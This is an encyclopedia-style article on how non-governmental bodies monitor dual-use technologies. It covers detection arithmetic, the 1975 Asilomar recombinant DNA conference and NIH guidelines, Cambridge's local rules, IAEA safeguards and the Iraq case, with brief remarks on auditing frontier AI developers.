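# Non-governmental monitoring of dual-use technologies: history, designs, legitimacy and reach

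## What a private monitor is and what it needs

In non-governmental monitoring of dual-use technologies, bodies outside government gather evidence about technologies that can bring both great benefit and serious harm. This monitoring has taken many forms since 1945. Biologists who met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 set limits on their own genetic experiments. Private seismologists took instruments to nuclear test sites, citizens' groups began to track whether states keep their treaties, and companies that make DNA to order now check who is buying it. In 2026 some outside evaluators work inside the companies that build the most capable AI models. States have treaty inspectorates with a legal right to enter sites and examine records. Private bodies usually lack that right, which is a good part of why their work is hard.

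### Technologies with two uses

The phrase "dual use" has two meanings. Revill, Husbands and Bowman (2018), in *Governance of Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences*, explain that arms controllers traditionally apply it to goods, software and technology with both civilian and military applications. A 2004 report by the US National Research Council instead applied it to research that scientists undertake for good purposes but others could use to cause harm. A university laboratory with no military customer may fall outside the first meaning but within the second. A definition that covers both is knowledge, material or equipment that can serve both beneficial and seriously harmful purposes.

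In the most familiar example, from biology, drug makers alter the genes of microorganisms to make them produce antibiotics. Brockmann, Bauer and Boulanin (2019), in *Bio Plus X*, point out that advances in the same field make it easier to give a disease-causing organism greater virulence or resistance to treatment. Nanotechnology is the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre. A nanoparticle that carries a cancer drug past the body's natural barriers could in principle carry a poison past them too. An AI model that finds flaws in software can help a firm repair them or a thief exploit them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, give cyberattacks as their example of deliberate misuse of "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. In each case the worry, at the extreme, is a dangerous capability,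 meaning something a technology enables its holder, or an AI system itself, to do that could cause mass harm.

A complete ban is almost always easier to verify than a limit, according to *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), because any banned item that turns up is automatically a violation. This advantage encouraged American and Soviet negotiators in 1987 to abolish a whole class of missile instead of keeping a few. Dual-use technologies, however, have uses that nobody wants to ban, such as making antibiotics, so a monitor can rarely stop at showing that a technology exists and has to find out what people are doing with it. Brockmann and colleagues add that AI, robotics and 3D printing are harder to monitor because much of the technology is digital and civilian and private developers do most of the work. A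 monitor may therefore have no building to photograph and no ministry to hold responsible.

### Monitoring, verification, inspection and audit

People use the words "monitoring", "verification", "inspection" and "audit" loosely, partly because one organisation might do all four in the same month. Suppose that a plant grows bacteria for vaccines. Photographing it by satellite every month and counting the lorries is monitoring. Comparing the plant's declared output with its purchases of growth medium is verification of a claim. Sending a team to walk through the building for two days is an inspection. Reviewing the company's safety practice against a published standard, and delivering a report that the company must answer, is an audit.

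In UNIDIR's *Arms control verification* (2010), Andreas Persbo, then director of the Verification Research, Training and Information Centre (VERTIC) in London, describes monitoring as recording the progress of something over time, usually without ruling on compliance. Verification almost always includes such a ruling. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" more narrowly, to mean confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. Both uses fit a definition of verification as checking a stated claim or obligation against evidence that the checked party does not fully control. The last condition matters most, because a monitor that relies entirely on evidence supplied by a company has not independently checked the company's claim.

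Inspection is one way to get the evidence. UNIDIR's handbook defines an on-site inspection as a visit of limited duration to an area, site or facility to verify compliance. An inspectorate is a body with a legal right, under treaty or statute, to make such visits. A private body can sometimes look around a site too, but as a guest. In 2009 France invited non-governmental observers, including VERTIC, into its former plants for making nuclear-weapon material, a visit Persbo calls unprecedented.

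An audit has a wider aim. *AI auditing* (2024) defines it as an independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, with accountability as the explicit or implied goal. A company's own employees can meet this definition if they are separate enough from the people who built the system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) sorts auditors by who engages them. Internal auditors come from within the organisation, external auditors are independent but work for it under contract, and third-party auditors have no such contract. Brundage and colleagues use "third-party" more loosely, since their proposal allows auditors to be paid by the company they audit.

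### Who counts as non-governmental

A private monitor is a body outside government that regularly gathers and reports evidence on a technology's dangers or on compliance with rules. Private monitors vary in how separate they are from government. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, a network that reports on whether states observe the treaties against those weapons, took almost all its money from governments when Persbo wrote. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute is independent, but the German Foreign Office paid for its study *Bio Plus X*. Congress created the US National Academy of Sciences in 1863 as a private, non-governmental institution.

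State licensing is another way to mix public and private monitoring. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the American board that oversees the accountants of listed companies. Government would approve the non-profit's standards, and the non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The auditors would be private firms with something close to a state licence. For peace agreements, Inclusive Peace (2021) describes official monitoring bodies that must consult civil society, commissions that include civil-society representatives, and international missions in which those representatives take part, as well as groups that monitor entirely on their own.

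Who decides what a monitor examines and concludes is a better test of whether it is private than its funding or founding charter, neither of which seems decisive. A monitor is governmental if a ministry can rewrite its findings, even if it is private on paper. It is still private if the ministry can only withhold next year's grant, though that gives it a reason to be cautious.

VERTIC's own experience shows how the influence works. It evaluated an exercise in which Norway and the United Kingdom rehearsed the verified dismantling of a mock nuclear weapon. It sent its survey to the two governments for approval beforehand, in part because they were funding the evaluation, and the outcome will always remain confidential to them. Persbo presents this as a story about trust, since a less established organisation would probably not have been given access. That is fair, but VERTIC also gave up publication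 when it gained access.

### The chain from mandate to action

A private monitor needs five things for its work to change anything: a mandate, access, a way to detect what it is looking for, freedom to publish, and someone who acts on the finding. If one is missing, strength in the other four does not make up for it.

A mandate is whatever entitles the monitor to investigate and gives others a reason to take its findings seriously. It may be a treaty clause, a statute, a contract or simply public acceptance. According to *Information and International Agreements* (2010), some treaty systems let private actors make claims about a state's performance, while others reserve that power to states or central bodies. Many groups monitor states without waiting for permission, "whether States want them to or not", in the words of UNIDIR's handbook.

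A self-made mandate works well enough until a finding hurts someone. The monitor then faces a problem of legitimacy, because the injured party will ask what right it has to judge and why anyone should believe it. In 2006 VERTIC asked a dozen non-governmental organisations about such questions. All of them thought that such groups could usefully monitor compliance, but only half felt able to contribute effectively to assessing it, and few would have had full confidence in another group's assessment. The evidence is thin, since the survey was small, old and self-reported, but the doubts are telling because the organisations had every reason to overstate their abilities. Persbo attributes the doubt more to motive than to competence, since a group that campaigns on an issue may be suspected of finding what it wanted to find. International bodies face the same suspicion. Critics of the International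 Atomic Energy Agency's inquiry into the Chernobyl accident pointed to the agency's role in promoting nuclear energy.

Access determines coverage, the share of relevant actors, sites or activities that a monitor can see. Most of the dozen monitors VERTIC studied could routinely meet the appropriate officials, but they rarely got routine access to the relevant government records, especially where they suspected a breach. Ola Dahlman, who led expert work on verifying the nuclear test ban, notes in UNIDIR's 2010 collection that checking a declared site is fairly straightforward, but establishing that no undeclared site exists is far more difficult. Brundage and colleagues call the AI version the "completeness problem", because an auditor must confirm that it knows about every relevant system and training run. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) starts with a more basic requirement, that an auditor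 must first learn that there is an AI system to examine.

Once a monitor has something to look at, detection depends on skill and time. Non-governmental groups rely almost entirely on open sources. Several of VERTIC's interviewees relied on local partners or volunteers whose training varied widely, and only a minority said the people checking their data had enough time. Cheap satellite images have since made the work easier, but they do little for a monitor that needs to see inside a laboratory or a computer.

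Secrecy obstructs both access and publication. Firms guard trade secrets and states guard defence secrets, so they admit outsiders only on conditions. Some treaties, for example, let the host cover equipment or switch off computers while inspectors are in the room. A monitor may also have good reason to withhold its findings. Some are information hazards, meaning that spreading them creates risks even though they are true. A precise account of how a safeguard fails, for instance, may help someone defeat it. Brundage and colleagues note that AI developers already withhold some details of how people might use their models to make chemical or biological weapons. Yet UNIDIR's handbook lists the ability to publish immediately, without diplomatic clearance, as one of the few advantages non-governmental groups have over official ones. A monitor that promises confidentiality in return for access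 gives up some of that advantage. AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information.

Someone then has to act on the monitor's findings. The power to coerce states belongs to the UN Security Council, and no private monitor has anything like it. VERTIC's interviewees sent their assessments to the governments concerned, and little seemed to happen afterwards. Most said that states took an interest and commented, but few could claim that a government always took the results into account. A private body has to rely mostly on other people's reactions as its sanction. *Can AI be Accountable?* discusses a scheme in which informing an audience is the sanction stage of an audit. This is realistic, but any consequences then depend on the audience.

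A monitor whose findings have no consequences may even do harm. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of software that interprets DNA evidence, argues that an audit belongs to a larger process in which the audited body faces consequences or must act on the results. A badly designed or badly done audit can amount to "audit washing", which lends credibility to a defective system and leaves the public worse off than if it knew there had been no audit.

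### The arithmetic of detection

A simple probability calculation shows why coverage deserves so much attention. The numbers in this and later calculations are illustrative and are not estimates for any real monitor.

Suppose that a breach exists at one site, which could equally be any of them, and that the monitor can see a share *c* of all sites. Each check of a visible site finds an existing breach with probability *d*, so it misses with probability 1 − *d*. If the checks are independent, all *n* of them miss with probability (1 − *d*)^*n*. At least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *d*)^*n*, and the breach must also lie where the monitor can see it. The overall chance of detection is therefore

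P = *c* × [1 − (1 − *d*)^*n*]

Suppose a monitor can see 60% of sites (*c* = 0.6), each check has a 30% chance of finding a breach at a visible site (*d* = 0.3), and the monitor checks each visible site five times (*n* = 5). The chance that all five checks miss a breach is 0.7^5, or about 17%, so the monitor finds 83% of breaches at visible sites and about 50% of breaches overall. With one check it would find 18% overall, and with ten it would find 58%. More checks could never raise the figure above 60%, because the monitor can't see the other 40% of sites. If it could see 80% of sites, five checks would find 67% of all breaches.

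Even this overstates the monitor's chances, because a cheat who knows which sites are visible will not choose a site at random. If he can move his work to a hidden site, the chance of catching him falls to zero, however good the checks at visible sites are.

A 50% chance of detection may be acceptable if the aim is to deter. UNIDIR's handbook argues that an imperfect verification system can still discourage cheating, because violators can never be certain of escaping notice. That holds only for violators who mind getting caught. The formula also doesn't account for how long detection takes. Paul Nitze, the American arms negotiator, defined effective verification in 1988 as the ability to detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side its benefit. Five checks spread over five years may reach the required probability of detection but still find a violation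 too late to meet Nitze's definition.

The strongest assumption in the calculation is that the checks are independent, meaning that if one check misses a breach at a visible site, the next still has the same chance of finding it. Real checks often share a blind spot, such as a substance the instrument can't detect or a well-hidden room. If all five checks succeed or fail together, they detect no more than one check would, and overall detection falls from 50% to 18%. For a milder case, suppose that half of all breaches are crude, with a 55% chance of discovery per check, and half are careful, with a 5% chance. The average is still 30%, but five checks now find 98% of the crude breaches at visible sites and only 23% of the careful ones, and overall detection is 36%. The careful breaches, which may well be the ones that matter most, account for nearly all the misses at visible sites.

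Different kinds of evidence help more than repetition, because something that defeats a camera may not defeat a review of purchase records. Peers can catch mistakes in reasoning, but ten groups that read the same satellite image have roughly as much evidence about the site as one group would. This is a reason for some caution about Persbo's view that the strength of non-governmental monitors lies in their numbers, and that sharing work with peers helps guarantee its accuracy.

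### False alarms

Besides missing breaches, a monitor can accuse the innocent, and it will do so often where breaches are rare. If 10 of 1,000 sites are in breach, a test with 80% sensitivity (it flags 80% of real breaches) and a 5% false-alarm rate (it flags 5% of compliant sites) will flag 8 violators and about 50 compliant sites. An accusation based on the test alone would therefore be wrong about six times in seven. This happens because compliant sites outnumber violators by 99 to 1, not because the test is especially poor.

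Testing the 58 again would cut the list to about nine, including six or seven true violators, but would miss one or two others. This also assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. If a vaccine plant set off the first alarm because it handles dangerous bacteria for legitimate reasons, it will set off the second one as well.

The monitor could instead begin with sites that already look suspicious. Suppose prior information narrows the 1,000 sites to 100 and, generously, that all 10 violators are among them. The same test then flags 8 violators and between 4 and 5 innocent sites, so nearly two accusations in three are correct. This method is also cheaper, and a minority of VERTIC's interviewees gathered information only where they suspected a breach. Persbo objects on political grounds that singling out troublesome governments could call the monitor's objectivity into question, while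 routine and unprejudiced collection looks neutral but uses scarce money. A private monitor with a small budget may therefore have to choose between making more accurate accusations and appearing fair.

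## 1945–1977: scientists set limits on their own research

Nuclear physicists were the first scientists after the Second World War to organise around the dangers of their own field. Veterans of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in Chicago in 1945. Since 1947 it has printed the Doomsday Clock, whose minutes to midnight represent how close its keepers think the world is to catastrophe. *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) includes a history of efforts to avert disaster that uses the clock as its guide. In 1957 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, for the first of the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons.

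Both groups claimed a say because their members understood the weapons and some had helped to build them. But they had no right to enter a weapons plant, and governments could ignore them. The biologists of the 1970s were in a stronger position because they were doing the worrying experiments themselves and could stop. Time's *Doomsday* compares their appeal with one from 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data.

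### The pause of 1974

The experiments joined DNA from different organisms, making recombinant DNA, so that bacteria could copy it. In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, described a plan for one to a summer class at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. She wanted to put genes from SV40, a virus that can make hamster cells grow uncontrollably, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught the class, telephoned Berg in alarm. According to Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, Berg dismissed the worry at first, then talked to colleagues and abandoned the experiment a few months later. Berg also had his laboratory staff tested for antibodies to SV40. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, reports that all of them had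 been exposed to the virus, though none had fallen ill.

Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) went ahead with different genes. By 1973 they had joined plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own, and put them into *E. coli*, making the bacteria resistant to antibiotics. Boyer announced the result at a conference that June. The conference's chairs wrote to the National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg for advice.

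Berg's committee published its answer, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, in *Science* on 26 July 1974 (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974). It asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The committee asked only for careful thought before anyone put other animal DNA into bacteria. It also asked the director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. The signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place.

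The US National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says that scientists everywhere observed the pause. That may well be true, but nobody was responsible for checking. The field was small, and Boyer's laboratory was a major source of the enzyme that made the work easy. Anyone who broke the pause could also hardly have published the result without revealing the breach. This was probably a better safeguard than the appeal to conscience, but it offered no protection against people who never meant to publish.

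### The guest list and the agenda

The meeting opened on 24 February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. About 150 scientists came, along with some lawyers and 16 journalists. Berg appears to have chosen the delegates largely by himself, though Cobb notes that historians have yet to study the selection. The European Molecular Biology Organization encouraged its members to go, and more than twenty did.

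Matthew Meselson of Harvard was surprisingly absent. He had isolated the first restriction enzyme, the kind of protein that biologists use to cut DNA, and his campaign against biological weapons had influenced President Nixon's decision in 1969 to give them up. Cobb found no mention of a possible invitation in Meselson's or Berg's papers.

Nobody from Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists that grew out of protests against the Vietnam War, attended the Asilomar conference. The organisers considered inviting one member, Ethan Signer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), but he wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control research, and they did not invite him. Jonathan King, another member, thought that one left-winger among 150 delegates would have been "a set-up". The group sent an open letter demanding that the public take part in the decisions. Sydney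 Brenner, one of the organisers, later said that most people had read the letter and thrown it away, and that "pretty old people" had done the real talking while the graduate students kept quiet.

David Baltimore, an MIT virologist, opened the meeting by ruling out two subjects, the genetic engineering of human beings and biological warfare. This left the danger that an organism might accidentally escape from a laboratory and cause disease or ecological damage. Even this narrower subject was contentious. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now opposed both the pause and any declaration, as did the geneticist Joshua Lederberg.

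### Matching experiments to containment

The delegates at the 1975 Asilomar conference agreed, though not unanimously, that most recombinant DNA research should resume behind barriers matched to its estimated risk. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment.

| Risk | Examples of experiments | Main precautions, added to those above |
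|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Most DNA from cold-blooded animals | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | DNA from warm-blooded animals and most DNA from animal viruses | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, bacteria with a reduced ability to multiply elsewhere |
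| High | Work that could produce a severely harmful organism | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of waste and exhaust air, rigorously tested bacteria |

Whatever precautions they could take, scientists were to postpone experiments that used DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, genes for toxins, or more than 10 litres of bacteria able to make harmful products.

The "biological" barrier was the newer idea. Airlocks and filters can fail, and people make mistakes, so scientists would also weaken the bacteria until they could barely survive outside the laboratory. NIH later adopted rules specifying that, for one grade of weakened *E. coli*, no more than about one cell in 100 million should survive in the outside environment.

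Even with weakened bacteria, it made sense to limit the volume of a culture. As a rough illustration, a dense culture of *E. coli* holds about a billion cells per millilitre. By that standard, about ten cells would survive a spill of one millilitre, and about 100,000 would survive a spill of ten litres.

The ranking of experiments was less well founded than it appears in the table. Berg and colleagues conceded that estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first". They treated DNA from mammals as more dangerous than DNA from frogs because it seemed more likely to contain hidden viruses that could harm people. Stanley Falkow, a microbiologist who helped prepare the recommendations on plasmids, complained that the strictest prohibitions fell on people who worked with microorganisms. According to Yi, Falkow thought the virologists' interests had heavily influenced the discussion.

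The organisers left compliance to individual scientists. Until national bodies produced codes of practice, each was to use the statement as a guide in deciding whether an experiment needed stricter containment.

### The NIH guidelines and who checked them

NIH turned the proposals into guidelines in the summer of 1976. Its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, made up mainly of biomedical researchers, drafted them. The guidelines kept both kinds of barrier, with four physical levels from P1 (standard laboratory practice) to P4 (airlocks and showers), and three biological levels from EK1 (the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*) to EK3 (a weakened strain whose safety researchers had confirmed by feeding it to animals). Each permitted type of experiment had a required physical level and a required biological level.

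At a public hearing on NIH's draft guidelines, the microbiologist Roy Curtiss warned that people might think researchers had a vested interest in rules for their own experiments, and asked NIH to consult a wider group. Others objected that the rules would not cover work without government funding. NIH published the guidelines much as the scientists had recommended them.

Committees at the researchers' own universities were the first to review the experiments. NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withhold money from anyone who broke the rules, which gave the guidelines more force than most self-governance has. Private companies did not depend on NIH grants, so they could choose whether to comply. Legislators proposed legal controls in the 1970s, but Congress never extended the rules to industry.

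Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic recombinant DNA technique, and in June 1976 Cohen told a meeting at MIT that the university intended to require companies to follow the NIH guidelines as a condition of their licences. In principle, licences could bind firms that grant conditions did not reach. But Niels Reimers, who managed the patent, had conceded that the main safeguard was scientists' own responsible conduct, and Yi finds little evidence that patent control worked in the race to clone useful genes.

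During that race, a UCSF laboratory used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified, and the university investigated only after rumours began to circulate. Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher, began cloning the rat insulin gene with the plasmid in January 1977, wrongly thinking he was free to use it. He and his colleagues discovered the mistake on 4 February but continued to work with the clones, which they eventually destroyed. A more serious suspicion arose later, when the group published a version of the experiment that used a different, certified plasmid. They had apparently finished the work only three weeks after NIH certified that plasmid, and some doubted that they had done it as described. An observer who spent time in Boyer's laboratory in this period found that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

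This is one case, and most laboratories may have been more careful. But NIH did not discover the breach through an inspection, and a more discreet laboratory might have escaped notice.

Some scientists found lawful ways to avoid the guidelines, which required a P4 laboratory for cloning the natural human insulin gene. Boyer, who had founded the company Genentech in 1976, arranged for chemists to build an artificial gene, which the guidelines did not restrict. The artificial gene contained no unknown fragments of animal or viral DNA, so using it also removed much of the danger the guidelines addressed. Boyer's competitor Walter Gilbert of Harvard took his cloning experiments to Porton Down, the British biological warfare research establishment. Moving them avoided a delay at home but did not make the experiments themselves safer.

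### Cambridge sets its own rules

Gilbert was avoiding local rules in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT. In February 1976 Harvard placed a classified advertisement in a local newspaper for a public meeting about renovating some laboratories, without mentioning recombinant DNA. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler 2025) describes how Harvard biologists who opposed the planned P3 laboratory drew a city councillor's attention to the dispute. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had long enjoyed picking fights with the university, then learned of it from a cover story in another newspaper.

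Vellucci held hearings and asked whether the experiments would be safer in a P4 laboratory in an unpopulated part of the country than in a P3 laboratory in one of the nation's most densely populated cities. This was hard to answer under the Asilomar scheme, which ranked experiments by their biology without regard to who lived nearby. The council imposed a three-month moratorium and appointed the Cambridge Experimental Review Board to assess the danger to residents. Its members included clerical workers, physicians, neighbourhood leaders and a former mayor.

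The board reported in January 1977 that research could go ahead, with health monitoring and other restrictions beyond those NIH required. It insisted that decisions about risks and benefits should not rest with "the inner circles of the scientific establishment". It also saw an advantage in having outsiders as members, since they did not worry about universities losing grants or staff. Yet the board, like Baltimore at Asilomar, set aside the philosophical questions about genetic engineering. It changed who judged the safety of the research more than what was discussed.

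The council then made the restrictions law. It banned work that needed P4 containment, required strict compliance with the NIH guidelines and created a city committee to oversee the universities' committees. Baltimore complained to MIT's provost that he could not do research that NIH allowed. Melvin Chalfen, the city's health commissioner, was not persuaded. He thought the rules gave scientists a reason to create safer organisms if they had none safe enough for an experiment.

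Cambridge's authority came from its power to protect public health, so it could bind companies as well as universities. The city found the system harder to maintain than to set up. The council accidentally repealed the rules in 1978, and by the spring of 1979 the city committee had lost too many members to enforce anything. The mistaken repeal came to light in 1980, when the biotechnology firm Biogen asked about opening a laboratory. Biogen wanted the rules restored because it preferred a settled permit process to the risk of a new public dispute. The revised law of 1981 included annual inspections and made companies pay for compliance.

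### Whether Asilomar succeeded

Most accounts of Asilomar are favourable. The National Library of Medicine calls the guidelines an effective way to avoid problems while leaving researchers as much freedom as possible, and reports that within a few years experience had shown that the dangers were minimal. NIH began to relax its rules on DNA from higher organisms in late 1978, partly because researchers had discovered introns, stretches of DNA that interrupt the genes of animals and plants. Bacteria seemed to lack the machinery to process introns, so an animal gene in a bacterium was less likely to have any effect.

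However, a good safety record does not show that containment worked, because the record would have been good anyway if the organisms were nearly harmless. NIH's relaxation of the precautions is better evidence in the organisers' favour, since they had said in 1975 that precautions should be strictest at the beginning and change as knowledge improved. The delay was fairly short and probably justified by what was learned. Francis Black of Yale had taken a different view at an earlier safety meeting at Asilomar in 1973, where he argued that even five or ten deaths might be acceptable if research on cancer viruses saved many more lives.

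Critics of Asilomar object mainly to what its organisers left out. Just before the meeting, the working group on plasmids wrote that military uses were perhaps the greatest danger and called for a treaty banning them. The organisers omitted this passage from the statement they put to the delegates. Asked why, Baltimore replied that opinion was split on whether it was a practical question or a philosophical one about the right to free inquiry. Most delegates accepted Berg's compromise that some experiments should not be done with any containment then available, but better containment would not stop someone from releasing an organism deliberately.

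The Soviet Union had by then already started a secret programme, code-named FERMENT, to develop weapons with recombinant DNA. *Nuclear blindness*, a 1999 overview of the Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes, describes how an organisation called Biopreparat hid such work within nominally civilian biotechnology and pharmaceutical enterprises. Another paragraph from Asilomar would probably not have stopped it. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) point out in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, came into force a month after the meeting, and the Soviet programme continued anyway. The delegates can more fairly be criticised for planning only for accidents by well-meaning people, an omission Meselson might have pointed out to them.

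Baltimore had told the delegates that weapons were a serious matter but that the meeting was not designed to deal with them. Afterwards he raised the question with American arms-control officials. They discussed explicitly interpreting the convention to cover weapons made with recombinant DNA, and its member states adopted such an interpretation in 1980.

Critics also objected to the exclusion of social questions. The molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer complained in 1975 that the meeting had ignored the social and ethical consequences of this research, including the eventual engineering of human beings (Inf'OGM, 2025). Baltimore had said at the opening session that such questions involved values and politics and could obscure the technical discussion of hazards. He had a point, because the delegates could barely agree on containment in four days and were unlikely to settle the future of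 human genetics in the same meeting.

That defence is less convincing for commerce. Stanford filed its patent application in November 1974, four months after Cohen and Boyer had signed the letter asking others to pause. Berg knew about the application before the meeting, but most delegates probably did not. According to Yi, Berg feared publicity about it might derail the talks on safety. Stanford's lawyer said neither inventor would benefit personally from the patent. Even so, delegates deciding how soon research should resume had good reason to want to know who might profit from it.

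### The anniversary meeting of 2025

Organisers of a fiftieth-anniversary meeting tried to correct some of these omissions. In February 2025, the historian Luis Campos and the bioengineer Drew Endy brought 300 people from six continents to Asilomar, according to *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* in the Los Angeles Review of Books. Their subjects included artificial intelligence in biology, synthetic cells and the use of engineered organisms outside the laboratory. Immediately afterwards, the Hoover Institution and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development held a policy workshop with biological weapons on the agenda.

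Inviting more people did not settle whether the meeting was legitimate. In an open statement published in GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025), civil-society groups, scientists and academics disputed the democratic legitimacy of any proposals from the meeting. GMWatch campaigns against genetically modified crops, so its opposition was predictable, but some participants also had doubts. In *On Trust*, Kong (2025) calls the 300 attendees a "collective bubble". A participant writing for ISAAA AfriCenter, which promotes biotechnology, recalled being one of the few Africans there.

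The participants produced 27 non-binding requests, called "entreaties", each of which needed at least 30 participants as named authors or endorsers before publication, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*.

The 1975 Asilomar statement went further than that, because NIH could make funding conditional on following the rules that came out of it. Berg and colleagues also recommended some monitoring. They called for periodic health checks for laboratory staff, including blood tests, and research into ways of tracking escaped bacteria. They did not propose laboratory visits to check whether scientists complied, and the meeting created no body to monitor them.

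## 1957 to the present: treaty inspectors with a right of entry

The organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference never proposed laboratory visits, although nuclear inspectors had by then been visiting reactors for more than a decade. Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna in 1957, both to promote nuclear energy and to check that nobody turned it to military use. The agency's main authority now comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and each must sign a safeguards agreement that lets the agency's inspectors in. Chemical weapons have had an inspectorate since 1997, but there is still none for biological weapons, which states agreed to ban in 1972.

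### Accounting for plutonium

Under safeguards, a state first declares its nuclear material and the design of every plant that holds any. Plant operators record each receipt, shipment and loss, and the state sends the accounts to the agency in Vienna. Inspectors then visit the plant to check the accounts against the operator's records, and the records against the material itself. They count fuel assemblies, weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to the agency's laboratory.

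The agency bases its effort on the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make a bomb. It also aims to detect a loss sooner when the material is closer to being usable in a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Traditional goal for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
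| Fresh highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

These quantities allow for waste during manufacture, but some physicists have long argued that they are too large. The Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium.

Suppose that a plant which extracts plutonium from used fuel starts the year with 100 kg, receives 800 kg and ships 780 kg. It should have 120 kg left, but the year-end count finds 116 kg. The "material unaccounted for" is

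(100 + 800 − 780) − 116 = 4 kg

This gap is half a significant quantity, but it may not mean that any plutonium was taken, because plutonium sticks in pipes and every measurement has an error. For plutonium at this kind of plant, the agency's working standard is an uncertainty of about 1% of throughput, which here gives a standard deviation of 8 kg. If inspectors will tolerate a false alarm one year in twenty, they can't react until the gap reaches about 13 kg (1.645 × 8). A theft of 8 kg would set off that alarm only about 26% of the time. To detect it 95% of the time at the same false-alarm rate, the plant would have to cut the standard deviation to about 2.4 kg. The largest commercial plants can handle ten times as much plutonium, so accounting alone can't protect them.

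Seals and cameras reduce how often inspectors have to repeat measurements. An inspector can seal a container after measuring it, and if the seal is intact at the next visit, the earlier measurement still holds. Cameras watch the ponds where reactors keep used fuel. If a camera fails, inspectors have to measure the fuel again, usually on a random sample. Two used assemblies from a typical large reactor contain roughly a significant quantity of plutonium. If someone has replaced two of 400 assemblies with dummies, inspectors must examine 273 to have a 90% chance of finding at least one dummy, or 117 to have a 50% chance.

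The agency's director general reports the results to a board of 35 governments. If the board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it reports the breach to the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions or authorise force.

### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq passed these checks for years. It had declared highly enriched uranium fuel for its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and inspectors who came about twice a year found the fuel in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was building magnetic separators and centrifuges to enrich uranium of its own. It did some of this work at undeclared sites and some in other buildings at Tuwaitha. During routine inspections, inspectors could go only to agreed points where a plant handled declared material. The agency could request "special" inspections elsewhere, but it had never used that power to visit an undeclared site.

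Inspectors uncovered the programme after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, because the Security Council then gave them the right to go anywhere. In June a team caught up with a convoy near Falluja and photographed separator parts on the lorries while Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads. In September Iraqi forces kept another team in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors would not hand back documents about the weapons programme. It also emerged that Iraq had started a crash effort in 1990 to build a bomb from the fuel the agency had been counting.

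In the detection formula's terms, the checks at visible sites were good but coverage was poor. The Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that the agency's board approved in 1997, addresses coverage. A state that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuge parts, its exports of specialised equipment, its fuel-cycle research and the use of every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can ask to see these places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already on the site. They can wipe surfaces for particles of uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to clean away completely. They also compare the declaration with satellite images and trade data, so a state hiding an enrichment plant has to hide its suppliers too.

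This makes undeclared sites harder to conceal but doesn't reveal them all. The protocol is voluntary, and more than 140 states have brought it into force. Iran applied it provisionally from 2016 and stopped in February 2021.

### Chemical plants and their secrets

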